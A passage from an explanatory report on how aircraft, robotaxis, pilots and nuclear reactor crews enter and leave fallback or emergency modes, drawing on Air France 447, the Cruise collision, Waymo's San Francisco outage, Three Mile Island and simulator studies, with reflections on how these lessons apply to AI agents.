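Flight 447 switched to alternate law at 2:10:05, when one measurement dropped for less than a second while another was already failing. The speed on the captain's side was correct again after 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed about half a minute after that. The aircraft still stayed in alternate law until it hit the sea, a little over four minutes after the switch.

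The crew lost other functions in the same few seconds, and these had different exit rules:

| Function | Rule for return | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director (crossbars that show the pilot where to steer) | Automatic, about a second after enough sensors are valid again | Returned four times within 40 seconds |
| Autopilot and automatic thrust | A pilot must press a button once the sensors are valid again | Nobody re-engaged them |
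| Normal law | No return in this case | Alternate law to the end |

The flight director shows why a designer might prefer a latch. Its crossbars disappeared and reappeared as the probes froze and cleared. If the control law had followed the same rule, the aircraft's response to the same stick movement would have changed every few seconds while the pilot was trying to steady it by hand. A latch prevents this switching, whereas a minimum dwell time or a stricter exit condition, as in the control systems with proven rules for return, would only reduce it.

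Agreement between sensors is also weak evidence that they are right. Two probes blocked by the same ice can give the same wrong speed, and the BEA warns that an autopilot re-engaged then could move the controls in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed. In two of 13 similar incidents that the investigators studied, the crews reconnected the autopilot when two speeds agreed but were both wrong.

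A function that returns automatically can also come back with a different target. Before the icing, the flight director was guiding the aircraft to hold altitude. When the flight director's crossbars came back at 2:10:26, they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, which changed to 1,400 feet per minute at 2:10:42. A pilot who followed them would have kept climbing at an altitude where the aircraft had little speed to spare.

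The latch leaves the aircraft without its protection even after the sensors have recovered. The BEA says that this kind of icing generally affects a probe for only a minute or two, but the latch can last for the rest of a long flight. On flight 447, the pilot kept pulling the nose up, which normal law guards against.

The timing leaves it uncertain whether the latch caused the crash. Two of the three speed measurements were reliable again by about 2:10:47, four seconds before the continuous stall warning began. A rule that restored normal law at that moment might have prevented the stall, but one that waited for all three speeds to agree would have acted about 20 seconds later, when the aircraft was already stalling. A designer choosing between these rules in advance would have had good reason to prefer the slower one, because two blocked probes can give the same wrong speed.

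The BEA lists six events that led to the accident. The first is the temporary disagreement between the airspeeds, which disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into alternate law, a fallback mode. The other five concern what the crew did or failed to recognize. The list does not include the failure to leave alternate law.

The stall warning had the opposite fault, because it was not latched and stopped when its sensor readings became invalid. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers reject the readings of the angle at which air meets the wing, and the warning can't sound. Designers did this to prevent false alarms at low speed. On flight 447, the warning stopped after 54 seconds, when the angle was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started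 again. Anyone who thought the silence meant the stall had ended would have wrongly concluded that pushing the nose down, the one action that was helping, had made things worse.

The computers compared speeds, changed the control law and silenced the warning by following rules that engineers had written, and no learned agent was involved.

### The Cruise collision and the wrong fallback

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned largely by General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent later examined the technical causes and found that the car's left wheel ran over the woman before the car stopped, according to the insurance publication Carrier Management (2024).

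The car mistook a frontal impact for a side collision, so it responded by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop in place. It moved forward about 6 meters at 12.4 km/h with the woman underneath, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. She was severely injured.

The car selected the wrong fallback because of a wrong diagnosis, then continued with it. The fallback did not outlast its trigger, since no hazard had cleared and the car had no reason to return to normal driving. The incident could be described as leaving a stop too early, but the car moved because its emergency procedure was to pull over, not because it had determined that the danger was over.

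The case is still relevant because an agent may need to leave a fallback when the diagnosis behind it turns out to be wrong, even if the hazard hasn't cleared. The agent then needs to switch to a different fallback. The car's sensor data included some of the evidence needed to correct the diagnosis. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her as a person.

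Exponent also found that the car failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the curb. If the maneuver was meant to get the car out of traffic, the car had less need to move than its location data indicated. This part of the case most resembles staying in a fallback mode too long, because part of the condition for leaving the mode may already have been met. Even with correct location data, the car might still have pulled closer to the curb.

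The movement lasted only a few seconds, so a remote operator could hardly have stopped it in time. Any check on the diagnosis had to happen in the car, before or during the movement. It is unclear from Exponent's reported findings whether a trained model or a hand-written rule classified the impact, so it is also unclear whether learning contributed to the mistake.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

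On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage produced so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

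In these cases, uncertainty about the intersection triggered the fallback, which was to wait until a human answered. The car could then leave even if the signal was still out. A car could have been right about when to cross and still have had to wait, so the cars lacked permission to leave the fallback on their own.

The rule worked when few cars were requesting confirmation. Waymo says that it introduced the rule as a precaution early in its deployment and that it was effective during smaller outages. By the time of the power cut, the company had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian report, puts the number of remote assistants at about 70.

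An invented example shows why the delay can appear suddenly and then last. Suppose 70 assistants each answer one request a minute. At 60 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If an outage raises this to 100 a minute for half an hour, 900 requests build up, and the last car in line waits about 13 minutes. When demand falls back to 60, the assistants can clear only 10 extra requests a minute, so the backlog takes another hour and a half to clear. Cars therefore keep waiting in fallback mode after the outage ends, even though every car and assistant follows the rules.

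Stopped cars can also delay one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that some of the Waymos were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free certain cars first. That is hard if they handle each request separately.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation of public records by the magazine *Fast Company*, reports that Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day, and that people had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures are second-hand. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how often the cars got stuck, and dividing 1,600 by 7,000 wouldn't give a failure rate, because a car can stop more than once and for reasons other than a dark signal.

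Waymo paused its service during the outage, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service a day later. Waymo then announced three changes: a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages so they can cross intersections more decisively, revised emergency procedures, and more training for police and firefighters. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had increased its capacity to bring in extra staff during a crisis, but gave no details, according to Blasting News.

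The software update should make the cars ask for help less often. It changes when they enter the fallback, but Waymo doesn't mention any new rule for a car whose request goes unanswered. Waymo could add a time limit, like those in transfer-of-control strategies, after which the car decides for itself. The 7,000 successful crossings give only limited support for that idea. Cars probably asked for help at the more confusing intersections, so those that crossed unaided may have faced easier ones.

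Extra staff would more directly help driverless cars leave fallback mode, if they were available during the disaster. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

### Cases reported in 2026

Later reports suggest that stuck cars remained a problem. Blasting News counts at least six occasions on which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo during an emergency. In one case, in August 2025, a car near a roadside fire in Redwood City could not get through slowed traffic even with remote help. A highway patrol officer drove it to a parking lot about 30 minutes after the call.

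Human confirmation can also end a fallback too early. Blasting News describes an incident, reported by the NTSB, in which a remote assistant told a Waymo to continue past a school bus whose warning lights were flashing. Hiring more assistants would shorten the wait for confirmation but wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake, and pressure to clear a backlog could make it more common.

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. This isn't evidence that the cars failed to leave a fallback mode, because sitting in traffic isn't one. But a car waiting for permission to leave a fallback mode also drains its battery, and if it waits long enough, it can't leave even with permission.

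### What incident reports leave out

Investigators write reports about accidents, so a reader sees many fallbacks that ended badly and few that ended well. In 13 incidents similar to Air France 447, no aircraft left its safe range of speeds and angles, although 12 stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. In the other, the change was temporary. These incidents make latching a control law look less dangerous than Air France 447 does on its own. However, the investigators chose these flights because they had both recordings and crew accounts, so the group leaves out aircraft that never returned. It also can't show whether the latch made the flights safer than an automatic return to normal law would have.

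Real incidents have no fresh-start control, though a simulation can sometimes supply part of one. The BEA simulated flight 447 without the pilot's stick inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. A similar run with the pilot's inputs and normal law restored would have tested the effect of the latch. However, the model was valid only until 2:10:54, when the aircraft left the conditions that test pilots had measured. If normal law had returned at 2:10:47, the simulation could have followed the result for only seven seconds, unless normal law's protection had kept the aircraft within those conditions.

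Companies also control much of the evidence. In early communication with some regulators, Cruise said only that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). That account implied that the fallback had worked. California suspended the company's driverless license three weeks after the collision. Cruise hired a law firm, which later reported that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'.

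The three main cases are also weak evidence about learned agents. Hand-written rules governed the Airbus, and Waymo doesn't say which parts of its driving system are learned or whether training affects when a car requests confirmation. According to Waymo, the cars waited until a human answered, so even a fully learned driving system would have had little control over when to leave that state. The only agents in these cases known to have learned their behavior from experience were the human pilots of flight 447.

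## Pilots and nuclear operators who continue a plan or procedure

Pilots and reactor operators also learn from training and experience when to change what they are doing, and researchers have studied them for much longer than artificial agents. Most of the aviation research concerns *plan continuation error*, which means continuing a plan despite evidence that it should change. The plan is nearly always the normal one. For example, a crew keeps flying toward its destination when it should turn back, or keeps descending to land when it should climb away and try again. Researchers have studied the opposite error, staying too long in an emergency procedure, much less.

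The two errors may have different causes. Pilots might continue a flight because people tend to keep doing what they are already doing, or because they want to arrive. In an emergency mode, the first tendency would keep them there too long, while the wish to arrive would make them leave too early. Evidence that pilots are slow to abandon a flight therefore doesn't show that they would be slow to leave an emergency mode.

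### What accident records can show

The NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents of US airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's behavior was a cause. It concluded that tactical decision errors, meaning poor choices rather than slips in carrying out a good one, contributed to 25 of them. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, examined these cases and found that crews commonly continued with their original plan despite signs that another course might be wiser. Orasanu, Martin and Davison (2001) later classed about three-quarters of the tactical decision errors as plan continuation errors, most of which occurred during approach and landing.

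Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2007) studied 19 airline accidents and reached a similar view. A Flight Safety Foundation article on the research lists plan continuation bias, the tendency behind such errors, among the most common themes. One of its examples is American Airlines flight 1420, which ran off the end of a runway at Little Rock in 1999 after the crew continued an approach into a thunderstorm. A NASA slide presentation (2009) lists other recurring themes, including snowballing workload and ambiguous situations in which the best action is unclear.

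These counts don't establish that crews continue too often. Suppose crews meet the same doubtful weather 10,000 times, divert 9,000 times and continue 1,000 times, and one in 500 of the flights that continue crashes. Investigators would then have two accidents, both on flights that continued, even though crews diverted 90% of the time. Orasanu and Martin acknowledge that nobody knows how many flights continued safely.

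Hindsight also makes it hard to say which decisions were errors. Orasanu and Martin note that in wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, one aircraft may land safely and the next may not, even if both crews made the same decision. They therefore prefer to judge how a crew reached its decision. It is easier to say that a crew misread the weather, because there was a correct reading, than that it chose the wrong airport when each of the two had advantages. They also suggest looking for the same faulty reasoning in reports of incidents where nothing serious happened, which would partly fill the gap in the accident record.

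Crews are sometimes right to continue. Diverting uses fuel and strands passengers, so under the two-threshold rule a crew already in flight should need stronger evidence to divert than it would have needed to stay on the ground.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's article, other skilled crews who knew only what the accident crews knew at each moment would be vulnerable to the same errors. Whether a crew errs depends at least as much on a partly random mix of workload, available information and social pressure as on the pilots themselves.

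### Proposed causes of continuing

Orasanu and Martin propose four causes, the first of which is ambiguity. Weather and some mechanical faults get worse gradually, and a crew may not update its understanding of the situation quickly enough. A crew that diverts may also have to justify the expense afterward, which is harder if the evidence was unclear, so it may wait for a clear sign that comes too late.

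Crews may also underestimate the risk because the same choice has worked before. A pilot who has landed in bad weather fifty times expects to succeed the next time, and will usually be right. The pilot keeps taking a bad option because its worst result is rare. This is roughly the opposite of the hot stove effect, in which a learner avoids a good option after one bad result. A pilot who has never had a bad experience may also lack a baseline for recognizing when things start to go wrong.

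Another cause is conflicting goals. Airlines want flights to arrive on time and save fuel, and other pilots may admire boldness. The benefit of arriving on time is certain, while the danger is only possible. Finally, crews may not think through what will happen if they continue. Stress makes this worse by reducing how much people can hold in mind. It also tends to make them fall back on their most familiar response, which may be wrong in an emergency because emergencies are rare.

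Psychologists have also suggested that people take more risks when they see their options as losses. A pilot who thinks of turning back as losing the time and money already spent on the flight might risk continuing. If so, pilots should become more reluctant to turn back as a flight goes on, which researchers can test in a simulator.

### Flying into worsening weather

Pilots who are not qualified to fly by instruments must stay in weather clear enough to fly by sight. *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000) reports that between 1990 and 1997, flights by sight into weather that was not clear enough accounted for 2.5% of accidents in US general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) but about 11% of the deaths.

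They put 32 pilots from a university training program in a simulated Cessna 172 and asked them to imagine a solo flight of about an hour. After 45 minutes, visibility fell from 5 miles to 2 and the cloud base dropped from 5,000 feet to 1,500, which was below the minimum for flying by sight. The pilots had five minutes to flip a switch if they wanted to divert. Ten did, and 22 kept flying. The two groups had similar flying experience but differed in other ways:

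| Average for each group | Continued | Diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of visibility | 1.41 miles | 0 miles |
| Overestimate of the cloud base | 2,270 feet | 2,213 feet |
| Rating of own skill and judgment (4 = average pilot) | 4.64 | 4.25 |
| Estimated chance that weather is the cause, if there is an accident | 34% | 50% |

Pilots' estimates of visibility best distinguished those who continued from those who did not. A formula combining these estimates with their ratings of their own skill and of how often they took risks correctly classified 87% of the pilots. But guessing that every pilot continued would have been right for 69%, and Wiegmann and Goh report no test of the formula on new pilots.

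The result suggests that many pilots continued because they thought the weather was better than it was. But they gave their estimates after the flight, and the decision to continue may have led them to remember the weather as milder. A pilot who would have turned back in the sixth minute also counted as continuing.

The experiment was a poor test of social pressure because there were no passengers or next customer. The two groups gave similar ratings to factors such as impressing passengers or returning the aircraft in time for the next customer, but Wiegmann and Goh think these questions may have been too remote from the simulated flight to get valid answers.

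Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, provide better evidence because they varied whether pilots met bad weather early or late in a simulated cross-country flight. The pilots who met it early flew further into it before diverting, and their estimates of the conditions were more optimistic. If pilots continued because of what they had already invested, those who met the weather late should have flown further into it. Pilots with more flying experience tended to turn back sooner.

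Wiegmann and colleagues conclude that misjudgment and inexperience explain at least part of the behavior better than reluctance to waste the flight does. The early group may have been optimistic because these pilots had recently seen good weather and gave it too much weight. Better information should help if pilots mostly misread the weather, but it would help much less if they knew the weather was bad and continued because they had come so far.

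In other conditions, a pilot's investment in the flight may still affect whether he continues. In a scenario about flying low along a coast under cloud, pilots who had already covered more distance were more likely to continue. A simulated flight also takes little of a pilot's time and none of his money, so he loses almost nothing by turning back. Udo-Imeh, in *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*, warns that nearly all the work on this question has used simulators and that applying the results to real flights is risky.

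An AI agent in a fallback mode could also misjudge conditions, in either direction. It could overestimate the current hazard and stay too long because it gives too much weight to how things looked when the emergency began, or it could leave too early because it gives too much weight to a brief improvement. The weather experiments support misjudgment as a cause of continuing, but they don't show which mistake would be more common, because the weather was getting worse in all of them.

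### Three Mile Island

Reactor operators face the decision to leave an emergency mode more directly than pilots do. A pressurized-water reactor keeps its cooling water under high pressure so that it stays liquid far above its usual boiling point. If a leak lets the pressure drop, the water can boil around the fuel, and steam removes heat much less effectively than liquid water. The fallback is *safety injection*, in which pumps force extra water into the cooling system. Operators can't just leave the pumps on, because too much water would squeeze out the pocket of steam that cushions the system's pressure at the top of a tank called the *pressurizer*. Without that cushion, small changes could cause damaging jumps in pressure.

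On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened as designed but then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed.

Safety injection started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The reactor was losing water through the open valve, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer and steam was forming elsewhere in the system. The operators saw the rising level and concluded that the system was getting too full. Less than three minutes after injection began, they shut off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop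 the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

This was a premature exit. The operators had been trained to worry about overfilling the system, and they relied on one instrument that normally showed how much water there was. The leak made that instrument misleading. The falling pressure didn't fit their explanation and gave them the evidence they needed, but no rule required them to check it before they reduced the flow.

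Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. A relief valve stuck open there too, the level rose, and the operators cut off injection. But the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged. The two events support Orasanu and Martin's argument that the result of a decision is a poor guide to its quality.

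### Written conditions for stopping and restarting injection

In April 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered plants of the Three Mile Island design to follow a stricter rule. Once injection had started automatically, operators had to keep it running for at least 20 minutes and until the water in the main pipes was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. They could stop it sooner only if separate low-pressure pumps had taken over. If they could not maintain the 50°F margin after stopping injection, they had to restart it.

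The rule sets a minimum time before exit, a condition for exit and a condition for re-entry. It also replaces the misleading pressurizer level reading with *subcooling*, which is how far the water is below its boiling point. Subcooling is a more direct measure of the danger because the water can be close to turning into steam whatever the level in the pressurizer.

Westinghouse, which designed many other American reactors, later developed guidelines that use several conditions together. The actual numbers differ between plants:

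| What operators check | Condition for reducing injection | Condition for restarting it |
|---|---|---|
| Subcooling | Above a set margin | Below a set margin |
| Heat removal | Enough water in, or flowing to, the steam generators | None (a separate procedure covers this) |
| Pressure of the reactor's cooling water | Steady or rising | None of its own, but a fall can send operators back to the leak procedure |
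| Water level in the pressurizer | Above a set level | Operators can't keep it above a set level |

All four conditions must hold before operators reduce injection, but either of the two restart conditions is enough to resume it. This difference makes sense if stopping too early can melt the core and running the pumps somewhat longer does less harm. Under these rules, operators at Three Mile Island would have had to keep the pumps on because pressure was falling and the water was not subcooled, even though the water level met its condition.

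### Crews caught between two procedures

Even a carefully written exit condition may not fit an unusual accident. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested this for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. They analyzed 38 emergencies run on the training simulators of two nuclear plants, with up to 11 crews from each plant. They designed the emergencies so that written procedures would not fully cover them. In some, the reactor's cooling system leaked into a neighboring system. In others, the steam generators lost their water supply while a relief valve leaked.

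One crew handling a leak began to loop between two procedures. The pumps were adding water slightly faster than it was leaking out, so the pressure was rising. That met the leak procedure's exit condition, and the crew moved to the procedure for ending injection, where it turned off all but one of the pumps. The pressure and the level then fell, which sent the crew back to the start of the leak procedure. The crew turned the pumps back on, the pressure rose again, and the crew returned to the procedure for ending injection. Roth and colleagues note that this could have gone on indefinitely.

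The exit condition reflected the effect of the fallback as well as the state of the leak. The same problem made the car in the braking example change modes at every step. At this plant, operators could reduce injection only when the pressurizer level was above 4%, and they had reason to resume it when the level fell below 4%, so there was no gap between the two thresholds to prevent switching back and forth.

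The crew's technical advisor saw that the loop would never lead to the procedure they needed, a third one for cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure while it was still leaking. He suggested leaving the pumps off on the next pass so that the pressure would be falling when the crew reached the decisive step. An expert on the procedures later told Roth and colleagues that it would have been better to turn the pumps back on, as the procedure required, and then ignore the exit condition, because the first attempt had shown that the leak was too large for the crew to stop injection.

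Both solutions depend on remembering earlier events. A new crew that took over and read only the instruments would have found the exit condition satisfied and started another round. In a fresh-start control, the experienced crew would have been more likely than the new one to stay in emergency operation, and staying would have been the right decision. An AI agent that judged only the present state could repeat the loop for as long as it was allowed to run. To avoid this, it would need to record that it had tried to leave and failed, and use that failure as evidence about the hazard.

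Another crew wanted to enter the same third procedure but narrowly missed the written condition for it. The condition required the pressurizer level to be falling, but the level was rising slightly. The supervisor said he would have to make a judgment call and went ahead. Both crews were moving between emergency procedures, not returning to normal operation, so the experiment is better evidence about partial reversion than about ending an emergency altogether.

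### Returning to a procedure that no longer fits

The old procedure may no longer be safe after an emergency, because the fallback has changed how the equipment is set up. In one simulated emergency, crews lost the water supply to the steam generators and restored it by opening valves on an unusual route. The written instructions then returned them to the procedure they had been using before the loss, which included a step to close those valves. Closing them would have cut off the water again.

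All eight crews that worked through the old procedure left the valves open. One supervisor explained, "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again." The procedure writers had foreseen this kind of problem, and in their guidance they warn operators to use judgment so that they don't undo a critical repair. Roth and colleagues have also heard of a crew that did close such valves during a training exercise elsewhere.

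A later step, which posed a harder decision, required crews to start safety injection if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. Injection could interrupt the water supply that the crews had just restored. The crews' own actions had cooled the reactor, which lowers the pressure harmlessly, but a leaking relief valve would also lower it.

| Step in the old procedure | Crews that skipped it | Crews for which skipping was right |
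|---|---|---|
| Close the valves supplying the steam generators | 8 of 8 | 8 |
| Start injection because the pressure is low | 7 of 7 | 5 |

The two crews in the last row that should have started injection still had a leak, but they attributed the low pressure to their cooling. One started injection later, when the subcooling fell below its limit. The other hadn't started it by the end of the simulation. However, four of that crew's five members knew the scenario in advance and were supposed to stay passive, so its inaction is weak evidence of how a normal crew would behave.

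Being willing to depart from the written procedure helped every crew in the first case but misled two crews in the second. The results differed because in the first case the crews knew they had opened the valves themselves, while in the second they had to infer why the pressure was low. An agent returning from a fallback can more safely override an instruction because it would undo the agent's own recorded action than because of a guess about the hazard.

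These results also make it harder to judge artificial agents by whether they follow a written procedure. A strict checker would have failed all eight crews for leaving the valves open, although closing them would have restarted the emergency. But a checker that accepted any plausible explanation would have passed the two crews with a leak.

### Rigid following and failed adaptation

In *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail*, Dekker (2003) argues that operators can cause accidents both by following a procedure rigidly when the situation calls for something else and by adapting it without knowing enough about the situation or the effects of the change. Critics can later blame them for inflexibility in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. Dekker defends the view that procedures are resources people have to fit to the situation, and that knowing when and how to do so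 is a skill. He contrasts this with the view that procedures describe the safest way to do a job, so people make a system safe by following them.

The 1998 crash of Swissair flight 111 off Nova Scotia shows how hard it can be to tell whether a crew should have adapted. The pilots smelled smoke, turned toward Halifax and worked on the smoke checklist while preparing to dump fuel so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The fire spread and all 229 people aboard died. Canadian investigators calculated that, even if the crew had begun an immediate landing when they first noticed the smell, they would not have had time to reach Halifax and land safely before the fire made that impossible.

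Dekker recommends that organizations find out why practice departs from their procedures and train people to judge when adapting is safe. He doesn't propose more discipline or more freedom as a general cure, because pressing people to follow procedures would produce more failures from rigidity, and encouraging them to improvise would produce more failed adaptations. Reminding a language-model agent of a restriction involves a similar trade-off.

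The nuclear crews were cautious about adapting even when they had good reason to. In one leak scenario, ten of the 11 crews thought of closing a valve that might have stopped the leak, although their procedure didn't mention it. Six closed it promptly and four waited, three of them because they had no written guidance for closing it. Before acting, some crews checked whether they could reopen the valve or whether they would need the system it served. The same checks make sense for an agent considering an unplanned exit, because they concern how much harm the action could do if the diagnosis is wrong.

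Crews were also reluctant to use discretion that the procedures gave them. In another scenario, the procedure included a note that operators might need to start injection if conditions degraded. Most crews did not realize that this left the decision to them, and the majority let conditions get worse until they reached a numerical limit with explicit instructions. A vague condition such as "resume when it is safe" may likewise have little effect on an AI agent that also has precise rules to follow.

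The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about behavior in real emergencies. The researchers told crews beforehand that they were studying decisions in challenging emergencies, so the crews may have been unusually ready to doubt the procedures. The researchers also inferred what operators noticed from what the operators said aloud, which leaves out anything they noticed but didn't mention. The experiment also had no fresh-start control.

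### Which findings apply to artificial agents

Some proposed causes of human error, such as fatigue, wanting to get home and worry about contradicting a captain, don't apply to a program. Evidence that fatigue makes pilots worse at assessing weather is therefore no reason to expect the same of a language model, and rest or better teamwork training wouldn't help it. A model might still imitate a deferential copilot because it learned from human writing, but experimenters would have to show this separately.

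Other causes depend on the task and the available information. An artificial agent can also face evidence that changes gradually, find that a risky action has worked many times, or have a goal that rewards finishing the job more reliably than it penalizes rare disasters. Any agent, human or artificial, that followed the two nuclear procedures literally, with the same leak and the same pumps, would enter the loop between them.

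In the two leak scenarios, some crews split up, with some members continuing the emergency procedure while others looked for the leak. Other crews alternated between the two jobs. Roth and colleagues found that the six crews that split up began cooling the reactor after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for the ten that alternated. The groups were small and the crews chose their own way of working, so the faster crews may simply have been better. Still, the result is some support for having one part of an AI system carry out the fallback while another checks whether it still fits the situation.

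Roth and colleagues also compared crews of training instructors with an artificial-intelligence program on two versions of the leak. The project had built the program, called the Cognitive Environment Simulation, before the main experiment. It imitated some of the reasoning of operators in an emergency. The program and the crews used the same evidence and similar reasoning to identify the leak, but the program detected disturbances sooner and followed their implications more thoroughly.

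The comparison used only one crew of two instructors for each version of the leak. It was also uneven, because the instructors had to carry out the emergency procedures while diagnosing the leak, and mostly did their reasoning when the procedures left them time, while the program could concentrate on diagnosis. The project tried to add procedure-following to the program but ran out of time, so it never tested whether the program would have diagnosed the leak as quickly while carrying out the emergency response, or whether it would have stopped at the right time.
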